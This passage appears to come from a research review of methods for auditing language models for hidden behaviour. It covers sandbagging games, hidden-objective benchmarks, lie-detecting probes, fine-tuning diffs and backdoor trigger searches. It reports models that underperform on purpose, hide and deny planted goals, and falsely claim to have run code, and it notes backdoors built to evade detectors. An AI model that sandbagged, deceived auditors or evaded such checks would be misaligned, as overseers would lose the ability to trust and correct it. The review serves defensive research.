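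Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge answers, and it often recovered most of the hidden ability when the available demonstrations were moderately weak. Elicitation is therefore least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds its testers', because they may be unable to write good solutions or recognize them.

### A game with withheld abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), investigators had the harder task of working out which models were "sandbagging", or performing below their true ability on tests. One team prepared five models, and another investigated them. Two of the models were sandbagging, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits that might look suspicious.

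The investigators had the weights of all five models, plus a weaker model that they knew to be harmless. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, in this case to detect dishonesty. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one, with clear evidence for each accusation.

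| Model | Sandbagging? | Investigators' probability, phase 1 | Investigators' probability, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | On many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | On hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would average two and a half. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Their verdict on Oak was right partly by luck, because the test they suspected most was a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. The probabilities they gave likely overstate their confidence, since the rules rewarded figures above 90%.

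Methods that used only outputs caused most of the mistakes. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers took its 49.9% accuracy as a sign that it was aiming for 50%. Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, the equivalent of introns in genetic programming. These layers made Yew look larger than it was, so the investigators expected more from it and mistook its poor results for a sign of a hidden ability.

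Changing the prompt did not distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones either. Unrelated text, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the harmless models' scores just as much. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models.

Probes did better. The investigators trained them on a model's internal values after telling it to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Cedar scored high on many tasks, and a later check found lower scores when the prompt contained its password. But the probes also reacted to two of Baobab's harmless habits, using double negatives and repeating the answer options, and they did not work on Oak at all. The investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning about Cedar.

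The most useful method was to fine-tune each model on one correct solution from the test. This raised Cedar's scores so much that the investigators changed their minds about Cedar. They ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking exercises. A later experiment did try it, and the score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from fine-tuning did not come from withheld ability.

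Training could also improve harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. Training on the tested task was therefore a more reliable way to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but did not raise Oak's hacking score, although in Greenblatt and colleagues' models, training on one task had also unlocked performance on others.

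After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights. They divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. Picking the best of several noisy results favors lucky ones, so some gain is expected in both cases. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging.

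An earlier practice game with simpler models had gone much better. The investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its outputs, and they accused none of the three harmless ones. Detection therefore depends heavily on how much effort went into hiding the behavior. Ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a general success rate.

### Models that recognize tests

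Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently when someone is evaluating them. If a model could also recognize training, it might perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it might avoid giving good answers, which would leave no good answers to reward.

Password-locked models follow a fixed rule instead of planning, so they may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. But the sandbagging model might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about when to underperform, and investigators could read that reasoning.

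### Audits without a named target

Investigators auditing a model for a hidden objective start with less information than those in the sandbagging game, who knew what kind of behavior to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. That is a good result, but the game covered only one model, and people who know the answer cannot play again.

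*AuditBench* replaces the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

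| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal values meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that started many responses for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that had the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that had the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

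These figures depend on the agent's skill as well as on the tools. Without a helper model, the option to have the model continue plain text made almost no difference, partly because the agent did not use it in two thirds of the audits. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Reading a model's internals sometimes helped. In one model with a hidden skepticism about laws that regulate AI, the agent found the skepticism in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it also had a tool that breaks internal values into recognizable features. Two of the helper-model tools, which read only outputs, raised the number to 15.

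How the researchers had planted the behavior mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average in the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but only 22.2% of the time in the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and were better at not confessing. No tool raised success in the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that acquires a hidden behavior in ordinary training.

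The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. An agent must make ten guesses, so an audit can succeed even if nine are wrong. The agent would also have to make ten guesses about a model with no hidden behavior.

### Probes for false statements

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They tested the probes on eight models that had planted goals and denied them when asked. The text of such a denial is not enough to tell whether it is false, because a model without the goal could truthfully give the same answer.

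A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random false denial a higher score than a random honest denial. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for one that hid its mathematical ability.

A simpler method did about as well as the main probe. After the denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the main probe.

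For the model that hid its mathematical ability, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behavior. The researchers suggest that, without the example, the model might not "believe" it had the goal, so its denial would not look like a lie internally and the probe could miss it.

Another model recommended a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Like dormant code, the goal was detectable only if the test included the conditions that triggered it, in this case a business customer.

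This also complicates trials that report failure, since a lie detector may fail on a planted model because the model isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them held the belief they were supposed to be hiding.

A single probe may also be unable to catch every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUROC by 3.2 percentage points with one general probe. Matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 10.8 points, but they chose the matches after seeing the results. Investigators might achieve the larger gain if they knew in advance which type of deception to expect.

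A detector can also have a high AUROC and still have a serious problem with false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify information, and reported an AUROC of 97.9%. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% when the false alarm rate was limited to 1%. Even at the 1% rate, an honest run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

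### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If investigators have an earlier version of a model, they can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal values of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given the results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

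This success depended partly on how narrow the fine-tuning was. If every example is about baking cakes, a constant push toward baking improves the model's predictions on all of them. Nothing in the data limits that push to questions about cakes, so it also appears on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training.

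*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares output probabilities to find tokens that fine-tuning made more likely across ordinary text. It identified hidden objectives in some harder cases where the earlier method failed, including when the relevant examples were mixed with normal data.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods for finding hidden behavior on the same backdoors, planted in one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top. The best method compared the weights of the original and backdoored models, and it ranked a word describing the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

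Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but it failed on versions designed to evade it. Other versions evaded the weight comparison, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion. The researchers also had to know the right word in advance to calculate the scores, whereas an investigator would have to pick it out of the lists.

The study's most important addition was a set of control models trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in a control. It had detected that the trigger was in the training data, not that the trigger affected the model's behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe nobody had tested these methods against such controls before.

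### Searching for triggers

Some methods try to recover the trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

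Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the biggest models.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorized some of the poisoned examples, which the scanner then tries to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a backdoored model they had trained had memorized such examples.

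Investigators may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If a thousand different patterns activated a backdoor with a 40-bit trigger, random testing would find one in about a billion tries on average, instead of a trillion.

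Haselhorst and colleagues look for prompts related to the trigger. They take a second model, presumed clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then measure how far apart the two models are on each new prompt x:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_ref,ₗ(x) − h_sus,ₗ(x)‖

Here h_ref,ₗ and h_sus,ₗ are the internal values of the second model and the suspect at layer l. The ordinary prompts almost never activate the hidden behavior, so the second model does not learn it. The gap between the models should therefore be largest on the trigger and somewhat larger than usual on related prompts.

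One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The gap was about 40 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and about 3 above when the prompt was similar but did not activate the backdoor.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and scored the top ten places. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.02 or less. Scores for eight planted backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. The ranking can help an investigator decide where to look, but a high rank alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, since a clean model's list would also have a top ten. The method also needs test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few such groups by hand because they expected any large collection of prompts to include some.

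### Behavior that nobody planted for the trial

A few trials have used behavior that the researchers did not plant. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B. Their ranking scored 0.49, which is within the range of scores for planted backdoors.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions. The AUROC was at least 98% for every model except the smallest. However, they used only answers that another AI model had classified as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier.

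The most direct comparison of planted and unplanted behavior comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on obvious examples of a behavior but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. They then compare how strongly the model shows the behavior with its score when all of those weights can change:

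R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable weights

If the model already has the behavior in some situations, changing a small fraction p of its weights should be enough to make the behavior appear more widely. No model learns the behavior if p is too small, and every model does if p is too large. Donoway and colleagues reason similarly when they use information to separate elicitation from teaching.

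The first test used five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a planted behavior that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish the two models in a pair, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs.

They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large search had found prompts that caused these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights changed, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviors. Another test used Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations. It took changes to 15 to 25% of the weights to make this model express distress about as strongly as it did after full training. Two models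 without this tendency did not reach that level with the same fractions.

These results are encouraging, but the control behaviors may be harder to learn for other reasons. For example, ordinary safety training may make it harder to train Qwen to recommend hard drugs, whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

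In all these trials, researchers already knew or suspected that the behavior existed. Investigators using Kane and colleagues' method do not need to know which situation triggers a behavior, but they do have to think of the behavior. The trials therefore show that some methods can confirm a suspicion about unplanted behavior, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods would discover a behavior nobody had thought of.

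### Removal without detection

Developers can also try to remove hidden behavior without first checking whether it exists. For sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues recommend doing this in the short term by fine-tuning models on the tasks they will be tested on. This requires good demonstrations, and the Oak results show that it may work only on the tasks used in training. Taylor and colleagues also tried training models to stop refusing requests. This did not improve any model's scores, and most scores fell significantly.

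*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialized form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Pruning is less promising, since it only partly disabled the backdoors in Chapagain and colleagues' trial. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, recommends using several defenses together.

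Filtering the training data prevents a model from learning an ability. It made O'Brien and colleagues' models resistant to relearning facts about biological threats. But developers have to decide what to filter before pretraining begins, so filtering cannot prevent an ability they did not anticipate.
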